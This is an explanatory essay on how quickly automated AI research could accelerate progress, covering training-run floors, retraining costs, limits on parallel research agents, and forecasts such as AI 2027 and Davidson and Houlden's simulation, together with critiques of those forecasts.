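In the series, computers become infinitely fast after four years, on the assumption that thinking is the only thing that takes time. If six months of every doubling were spent on manufacturing, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, the first doubling would still take two years, but the second would take 15 months and the third ten and a half. Only two doublings would be complete after four years, and the pace would never exceed one doubling every six months, four times the original rate.

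The size of the gains matters little to the theorem. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth turn takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity at a finite date.

### A loop that starts at 90 days

Nobody expects infinite progress, so a useful question is when a turn of the loop would take less than a day. Suppose the first turn takes 90 days, about as long as a training run, and each turn is 10% shorter than the last. The loop would reach that point after 43 turns, or about 890 days. If each turn takes half as long as the last, it would get there after seven turns, or about 179 days.

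Both of these loops meet Ord's condition on time, since the turns add up to 900 days in the first case and 180 in the second. But a loop can fail the condition and still speed up sooner than one that meets it. In a third loop, the turns take 90 days, then 45, then 30, with the nth turn taking 90/n days. Those lengths add up to infinity, so this loop can never reach infinity at a finite date. Yet its turns get shorter than a day after about 457 days, roughly half the time the loop with 10% cuts takes. By day 890 it has completed about 11,000 turns, compared with the other loop's 43. The theorem is a good reason to distrust curves that go to infinity, but it doesn't show how soon turns would become short.

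Now suppose that no turn can take less than two weeks, perhaps because training and testing a model always takes at least that long. The table shows the effect on the two loops whose turns shorten by a fixed proportion. It includes the time for 43 turns because, if each turn doubles software efficiency, 43 turns multiply it by nearly ten trillion. That is about the limit that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated for software improvement, and equals roughly sixteen years of progress at the baseline pace.

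| | Each turn 10% shorter | Each turn half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a turn takes less than a day, with no floor | 890 days | 179 days |
| Time until turns reach a two-week floor | 765 days | 158 days |
| Time for 43 turns, with no floor | 890 days | just under 180 days |
| Time for 43 turns, with a two-week floor | 1,115 days | 718 days |

The two-week floor slows the faster loop most. Sixteen years of progress would take almost two years instead of six months. Once turns have shortened to two weeks, progress stays at about ten times the baseline pace, because efficiency doubles every two weeks instead of every four and a half months.

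Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely, and that an intelligence explosion would therefore pass through phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When turns can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher but steady rate. Then the remaining improvements run out and progress levels off. The growth rate in the steady phase stays constant only if each turn adds the same percentage. If each turn added the same absolute amount instead, ability would rise in a straight line once turns stopped shrinking.

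An observer partway through this might not know which phase comes next. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the ability would never reach infinity, even though those three months look like the start of a curve that does. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, since the current generation time, and how much further it can fall, may be a better guide than a few months of rising growth rates.

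### Large gains in short turns

A minimum time per turn limits how often better systems appear, but not how much better each one is. If every two-week turn improved efficiency 256-fold, which is eight doublings, each turn would deliver three years of baseline progress. Progress would then be 78 times as fast as today, even if no turn ever took less than two weeks. Most of the change would come in jumps, with a much better system every two weeks and little visible improvement in between.

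It is hard to find eight doublings' worth of improvements in two weeks with AI researchers that don't get better until the turn ends. Much of the acceleration in the growth model comes from each doubling helping with the next, which can't happen within a single turn. A very productive turn also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be quicker. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that larger gains in one generation "do not necessarily shorten the next".

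For AI research to make a year of progress every day, each two-week turn would have to contain fourteen years of baseline progress, or an efficiency gain of about 170 billion-fold. If the estimate of ten trillion is right, one such turn would use up most of the improvement that is physically possible. That pace could therefore last for only about one turn, unless turns became much shorter than two weeks.

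### How long real loops take

AI companies run many loops of very different lengths at once. Ord estimates that an AI agent redesigning its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) takes seconds, while the search for a successor to EUV lithography (the process that prints the most advanced chips) takes decades.

| What changes in each turn | Rough length of a turn |
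|---|---|
| The software around a model | seconds |
| A test on a very small model | minutes |
| Further training of an existing model | varies, but faster than a full run |
| A new model trained from scratch | three months or more |
| More or better chips | years |
| A new technology for making chips | decades |

The shortest loops are also the most limited. An agent can improve its own scaffold for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

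Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a fast loop on a small model. Over two weeks, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did about 10,000 training runs, changing only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers) and some related settings. Both agents beat the human record, and the best result cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Even on a less heavily optimised task, a loop limited to a few kinds of change may achieve less in 10,000 turns than an unrestricted loop would in one.

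Loops that involve hardware may even get slower as they grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding to build it and having it. On current trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of chips by around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. By contrast, each improvement in hardware in Solomonoff's series arrives sooner than the last.

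A software intelligence explosion avoids the hardware loops but can't avoid training runs as easily, because many of the most valuable improvements, such as a new model design, have no effect until someone trains a model that uses them.

### Making training runs shorter

Until recently, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that their training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also found an economic reason for runs to stop getting longer. A company that starts a run later has less time to train before its release date, but it can use better algorithms and chips throughout. Beyond a certain length, a run would produce a better model if it started later.

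With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips giving 1.35 times as much computing for the money, training becomes about four times as effective each year. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is then

1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71,

or about eight and a half months. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027.

The same formula implies that the longest worthwhile training run would be about a month if algorithms improved ten times as fast, and less than a day if they improved 365 times as fast. At the faster rate, a model that had been training for a week would already be far out of date. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up, but the formula doesn't show whether they could still train better models in so little time.

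Companies could shorten training runs by giving up some of the benefit of better algorithms. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow the acceleration of progress. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its runs, which requires a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

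Retraining matters more in faster scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, retraining raises that to two doublings. In the intermediate worked example from Chan and colleagues, retraining would raise the number from about 2.6 to 3.6, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 23 months instead of 17. Efficiency would have to rise about 3,700-fold instead of 370-fold, because the company would use a factor of ten to shorten a 90-day training run to nine days. At 365 times today's pace, it would have to shorten the run to about six hours, then check almost as quickly that the new model was better.

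Forethought also built a simple simulation, and its results are much less reassuring. The simulation starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how long the simulated software takes to reach infinity, the point where the formula breaks down. The bottom row also assumes a faster start than the other rows.

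| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In this simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, rather than 20% longer. The estimates differ mainly because the simulation begins with progress already very fast but training runs still long, as might happen if full automation arrived suddenly. The 20% figure assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. Forethought concludes that if runs still take about three months when an explosion begins, and other kinds of improvement are modest, the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months.

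Both calculations may underestimate how long retraining takes. The simulation keeps adding training to an existing model, so the original 100 days of training never have to be repeated, but a new design might require starting again. The 20% figure assumes that halving a run's computation halves its duration, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much larger if companies can't spread the remaining work across enough chips at once. Each step in a training run starts from the result of the last. If an algorithm halves the computation in each step but needs just as many steps, a run on the same chips might not finish in half the time.

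The other way around the problem is to keep improving the same model. The column without retraining is the better guide for improvements such as better prompts, better tools, more efficient ways of running a model and perhaps further training. If these made up most of AI progress, training runs might hardly slow it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. A company could provide some evidence by reporting how much of each new model's improvement came from a new main training run and how much came from later work on the model.

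### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell argues that slow steps also limit how many researchers are useful. The standard growth model assumes that technology could advance at any speed with enough researchers. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

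His proposed correction adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps people or machines divide up research, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results, such as simulators and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that this technology can put to use. If a company could run 20 million automated researchers but its tools could usefully occupy only 100,000, then running twice as many would add nothing until the tools improved.

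Experiments that depend on each other are one reason for the limit. Suppose a project involves three day-long experiments, each comparing ten options, and the best options at one stage depend on the results of the stage before. Testing ten options a day takes three days and 30 runs. The team could finish in a day by trying every combination at once, but that would take 1,000 runs, and with ten stages instead of three it would take ten billion. More chips can therefore replace waiting only up to a point. Trammell mentions the extreme case of skipping research and trying every possible model. Storing all the possible versions of a model with ten trillion parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

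In a small-scale test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs in the cloud, an agent ran five-minute training experiments on 16 chips at once. In about eight hours, it reached a result that would have taken an estimated 72 hours with one experiment at a time. The agent could compare six model sizes in one round instead of six. But 16 times the chips made the work only nine times as fast, probably because the agent still needed some results before it could choose the next experiments.

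Coordination is the other reason. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, but Trammell notes that raising the limit is itself a research problem, with slow steps of its own. He distinguishes three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard growth model's predictions survive.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
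- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation can make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

The third case would look much like Ord's steady phase, although the cause is different. In both, progress could be many times faster than it is today without accelerating indefinitely.

### What happens when teams get larger

Several recent experiments give some idea of today's limits. In *Agensh* (2026), between one and 1,024 agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Larger teams were also faster. Eight agents needed about 90 minutes to pass 30% of the tests, and 128 agents needed about 30 minutes, so sixteen times as many agents were only about three times as fast.

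Adding agents can help less on work that resembles AI research. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared a single agent with four agents working in parallel on four tasks. The extra agents helped on three tasks but brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, the one closest to AI research. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that its largest team of research agents was never the best, and recommends using only as many agents as the available chips can keep busy with experiments.

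How the agents work together seems to matter a lot. According to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieve 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieve. Teams keep improving for longer as agents are added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added about twice as much to the score when it was part of a team. Organising agents into teams is a small example of better parallelization technology raising the limit, which Trammell's first two cases require.

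The largest example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about ten thousand agents working at once, so at least for some problems, the limit may be far above the size of any human research team. But nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much using more agents helped. Human researchers also still chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried ideas between groups.

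Some published formulas for team size can't settle the question because they assume part of the answer. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve that predicts the performance of a group of research agents from the number of agents and the time they have. The formula includes diminishing returns to both, but it also assumes that with enough agents, performance approaches perfection however little time they have, which is the assumption Trammell rejects. The curve may work well for the team sizes in the experiments, but we can't use it to predict what a million agents would do in an afternoon.

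Trammell's proposed experiment on training a small language model would measure the limit on a task much closer to real AI research. Every group would get the same amount of time, regardless of how many agents it had, so that researchers could separate the effect of crowding from the effect of running out of good ideas. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools and measure how much the useful team size changed. The repetition matters most because his three cases differ in how fast the limit rises, which a single measurement can't show.

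Trammell's longer paper suggests an easier check using the history of the same training task. If past improvements work well on their own, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If most help only when combined with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order, and a much larger team would have saved less time.

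## Forecasts of how far progress would be compressed

Without results from experiments like these, forecasts of the speed-up depend mostly on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expect that by the time superintelligence arrives, AI software research will run 2,000 times as fast as people alone could manage. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a simulation to forecast a much smaller speed-up, and think that more than three years of progress will probably fit into one year but ten years probably won't. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, which is mainly a forecast of when an explosion could begin.

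People can easily confuse the date when human-level AI arrives with the speed of progress afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think the world will change slowly after that. She suggests asking how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year once AI did all the scientists' thinking. Most of the forecasts in the table estimate something similar for progress in AI itself.

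| Forecast | How much faster | For how long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | no factor given | weeks or hours for the whole takeoff | argument |
| Bostrom, 2014 | no factor given | possibly days or weeks for the whole takeoff | argument and simple equations |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 10 or more, algorithms only | a year or less | past trend and judgement |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | 5, rising to 2,000, software only | about a year | small surveys, judgement and a simulation |
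| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | more than 3 (about 60% likely), more than 10 (about 20%) | one year | simulation with partly measured inputs |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | years of progress in months or less | not stated | a definition, with no probability |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic, for comparison | about 2 | the pace in October 2026 | test scores and judgement |

Only the last row is close to a measurement. Aschenbrenner's figure counts only progress in algorithms, so it is less extreme than it looks. If half of recent AI progress came from more computing power, as Davidson and Houlden assume, ten years of algorithmic progress equals about five years of overall AI progress.

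### Where "days" comes from

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point become far more capable than anything else in the world, "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". One of his reasons was that a self-improving system should either stall or improve extremely fast. Progress would stay at a pace people could follow only if research got harder at almost exactly the rate at which the system got better at it, and he saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

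The match can be approximate, because the pace would change only gradually over many doublings if r were close to 1. With the middle values that Davidson and Houlden later chose, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 5% longer than the one before.

Hanson mainly doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. He saw progress as the sum of many innovations that spread through an economy, so he expected everyone to speed up together. He still forecast fast growth, with the economy doubling every week to every month. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had data on AI systems doing AI research, because no such systems existed. By 2013 Yudkowsky was less specific, and wrote of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

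In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the pace of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. A takeoff could last only days if resistance stayed low and effort jumped, for example because the AI started working on itself. This framework is reasonable, but Bostrom had no measurements to put into it.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both forecast the time between two levels of ability. Turning that into a speed-up factor also requires an estimate of how long people would have taken to get from one level to the other.

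### The factors in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered three steps, from an AI that can do all the coding to one that is far better than people at everything. For each step, they estimated how many weeks people would need, without AI help or new chips, to match one week of work with AI.

| Milestone | Speed-up factor | Time for a year of unaided work | Unaided time to the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
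|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 73 days | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | about 15 days | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 1.5 days | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | | |

The factor rises during each step. For the last step, the calculation is

95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln(2,000/250) ≈ 0.16 years,

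or about two months. Altogether, nearly 120 years of unaided work would take about one year.

The last two factors compress a year's work into days and hours, respectively, but that work is what people would do in a year with a fixed stock of chips, after AI had already found the easier improvements. They would make much less progress than people make in a year today, when companies keep adding chips and have easier ideas left to try. A factor of 2,000 therefore means much less than 2,000 times today's pace, and how much less depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

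Kokotajlo and Lifland get the factor of 5 by multiplying several guesses. They assume that AI makes coding about 100 times faster, so researchers mostly wait for experiments. They guess that a company could then gain a factor of 1.5 to 3 by concentrating its chips on the most important project at any moment. Smaller experiments and less wasted computing power might each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments a little more. After a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

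For the factor of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine every researcher working 30 times faster on the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. They estimate from informal polls that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its usual rate, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best one multiplies it by another 2.5. The researchers' lack of variety roughly halves the total, to 26. A calculation from a separate survey of five people gave 24. A third method gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high.

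The two largest factors have the weakest support. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to compare a company staffed with its best researchers to one staffed with its median researchers. The median answer was that better judgement about experiments alone would make research 3.25 times as fast. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, above the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Applying the 3.25 factor twice multiplies the pace by about ten, which raises the speedup from 25-fold to 250-fold. The same reasoning gave a further factor of about 18 for superintelligence, but they lowered it to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which brings the total to 2,000-fold.

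The claim that a year's work would fit into hours therefore extrapolates from eight people's impressions of their colleagues to abilities far beyond any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long the last step would take unaided runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Three professional forecasters they consulted expected the middle step to take about a year instead of four months. The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

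### Critics of the 2,000

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what could produce the scenario's final speed-up, which it gives as 2,500. AI would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that now ruin half of them, and run each one with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Multiplied, those gains give 2,500. Any one of them would be remarkable, and some may overlap. For example, researchers may already use small experiments to choose which large ones to run.

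Second Thoughts also doubts the first factor of 5. Research also needs chips and data, so automating even 80% of engineers' work would not be enough unless AI also helped choose better experiments.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes the related objection that the slowest tasks would limit the whole process. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a company doesn't have to speed up a slow task if it can do less of it. Suppose half of researchers' time goes into running experiments and AI can't speed that up. Speeding up everything else could at most double the pace of progress. But if AI chose experiments that were ten times as valuable, progress could be far more than twice as fast, even though each experiment would still take as long.

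The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend almost entirely on how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this skill could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, mainly because they see no sign of a ceiling among humans. They call this highly speculative.

A very fast explosion would also leave little time to learn from the outside world. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, which discovered only by running a large fleet that its self-driving cars honked at one another when many gathered in a San Francisco car park at night. This limit matters less for the speed of AI research, which mostly happens on computers, than for the claim that the resulting AI would be better than people at everything.

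### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at full automation, when AI supplies 900 times as much thinking as the company's human researchers did. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe. Each run uses four numbers, which the simulation draws at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
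| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to more parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes from several rough methods. Five researchers estimated on average that AI would progress 5 times faster overall. Since software accounts for about half of progress, Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 times for software alone. Other methods gave between 15 and 28 times for a similar workforce. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements. Kokotajlo and Lifland apparently used the same survey of five researchers for their figure of 24, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

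Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of r, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, then lower it to 1.2 because the company would have no new chips and fewer easy improvements left. Each of these adjustments is larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the data can't show whether progress would accelerate.

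The most speculative input is how far software can improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Software could therefore improve about 10,000-fold just by matching the efficiency of human learning. They allow for another 10,000-fold to ten-billion-fold improvement because people learn from fairly little data, much of it irrelevant to AI research, and evolution didn't find the best possible learning method. With wide margins for error, they put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Recent AI progress has been worth about one factor of ten a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

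The first doubling of software takes three months divided by the initial speed-up, or about 11 days in the middle case. The simulation then uses

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

If r is above 1, doublings get shorter. But r falls by a fixed amount after each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so every run eventually slows down. Repeating this with many random combinations gives the following probabilities:

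| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. With no new chips, software would have to progress six times as fast as it has recently to fit three years of AI progress into one year, and twenty times as fast to fit in ten. Under the range they chose, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being above 6 and a 17% chance of being above 20, almost the same as the final 57% and 18%. Over a year, the runs in which feedback speeds up progress roughly balance the runs in which progress slows.

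Feedback matters much more over four months. Compressing three years of progress into four months requires software to progress 18 times as fast. The chance of an initial speed-up that large is only about 21%, half the simulation's 41% chance of that much progress. Ten years in four months would be one year of progress every 12 days.

If the initial speed-up, r and p were all at the top of their ranges, the basic formula would give a first doubling in about three days and a second in about two. Nearly all the remaining progress before the limits, up to 16 years' worth, would happen in under two weeks. This combination is extremely unlikely, and the formula sets no minimum time for training and testing. In a variant that allows for retraining, the overall probabilities hardly changed. In another variant, where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year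 rose to 32%, mostly because AI starts speeding up research earlier, when more improvements are left to find.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be three times as fast averaged over a year, and possibly ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. In their model, thirty years of progress is impossible because at most 16 years' worth is left. They call the work a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and wouldn't trust more than one significant figure. It assumes that researchers can replace experiments fairly easily (σ = 1), so the chances of such fast progress would be lower if they can't. Their simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

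### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since it published *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because it forecast a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027.

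AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed their dates only slightly but adopted a new method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

Lifland and colleagues made the large change to their forecasts on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo, who had expected the earliest dates, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately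 slow progress.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most produced a date in 2027. Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gives the end of 2027 or earlier. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating researchers' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from one company over about a year.

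The November forecast is less detailed about speed. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens and full automation arrives during 2027, less than a year would separate the two. They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence about a year after November 2026 if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Both forecasts imply that a great deal would happen within months, but neither is evidence for AI 2027's factors of 250 or 2,000.

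The 1.7 figure was a setback for some critics. Earlier in the year, Second Thoughts had pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the extra productivity AI 2027 had predicted for that point. Lifland and colleagues now say the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

### Doubts about the November update

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI deserves less credit for the faster progress at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would normally give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

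Tadepalli also distrusts researchers' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, reported speed-ups reached 12x. Tadepalli had used a lower figure, 7x, in an earlier analysis to explain the faster progress, but now calculates that if 7x were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree.

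OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. This comparison probably understates the total effect of AI, because the researchers would still have had GPT-5.2, but Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

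Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it doesn't show that a fully automated researcher would quickly become better than experts in law or biology. Someone who expects the need for new data to slow progress in those fields has no reason to change their mind because of the METR report.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two. He gives a somewhat less than even chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work. He disagrees with Lifland and colleagues mostly about the date, while Tadepalli also questions what would follow.

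### A larger survey

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked some of them about an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, within five years the feedback could cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". A little over half of those asked gave the argument about an even chance or better of being "broadly correct".

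The question's wording makes the answers hard to compare with the other forecasts. It covers all technology, so someone who expected AI research to become ten times faster but medicine and manufacturing to lag behind should have rejected the argument. But respondents had to accept only that the feedback *could* have this effect, which is easier than predicting that it will. The survey also took place before AI agents did any significant share of AI research, so it is mostly of historical interest.

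Participants in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047. The AI Futures Project now gives a similar chance of AI outperforming top experts about twenty years earlier. However, the survey question also covered physical work, and participants answered it three years before METR's report.

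As with other forecasts of dates, the 2047 figure doesn't show how fast the participants expected AI research to go after full automation.
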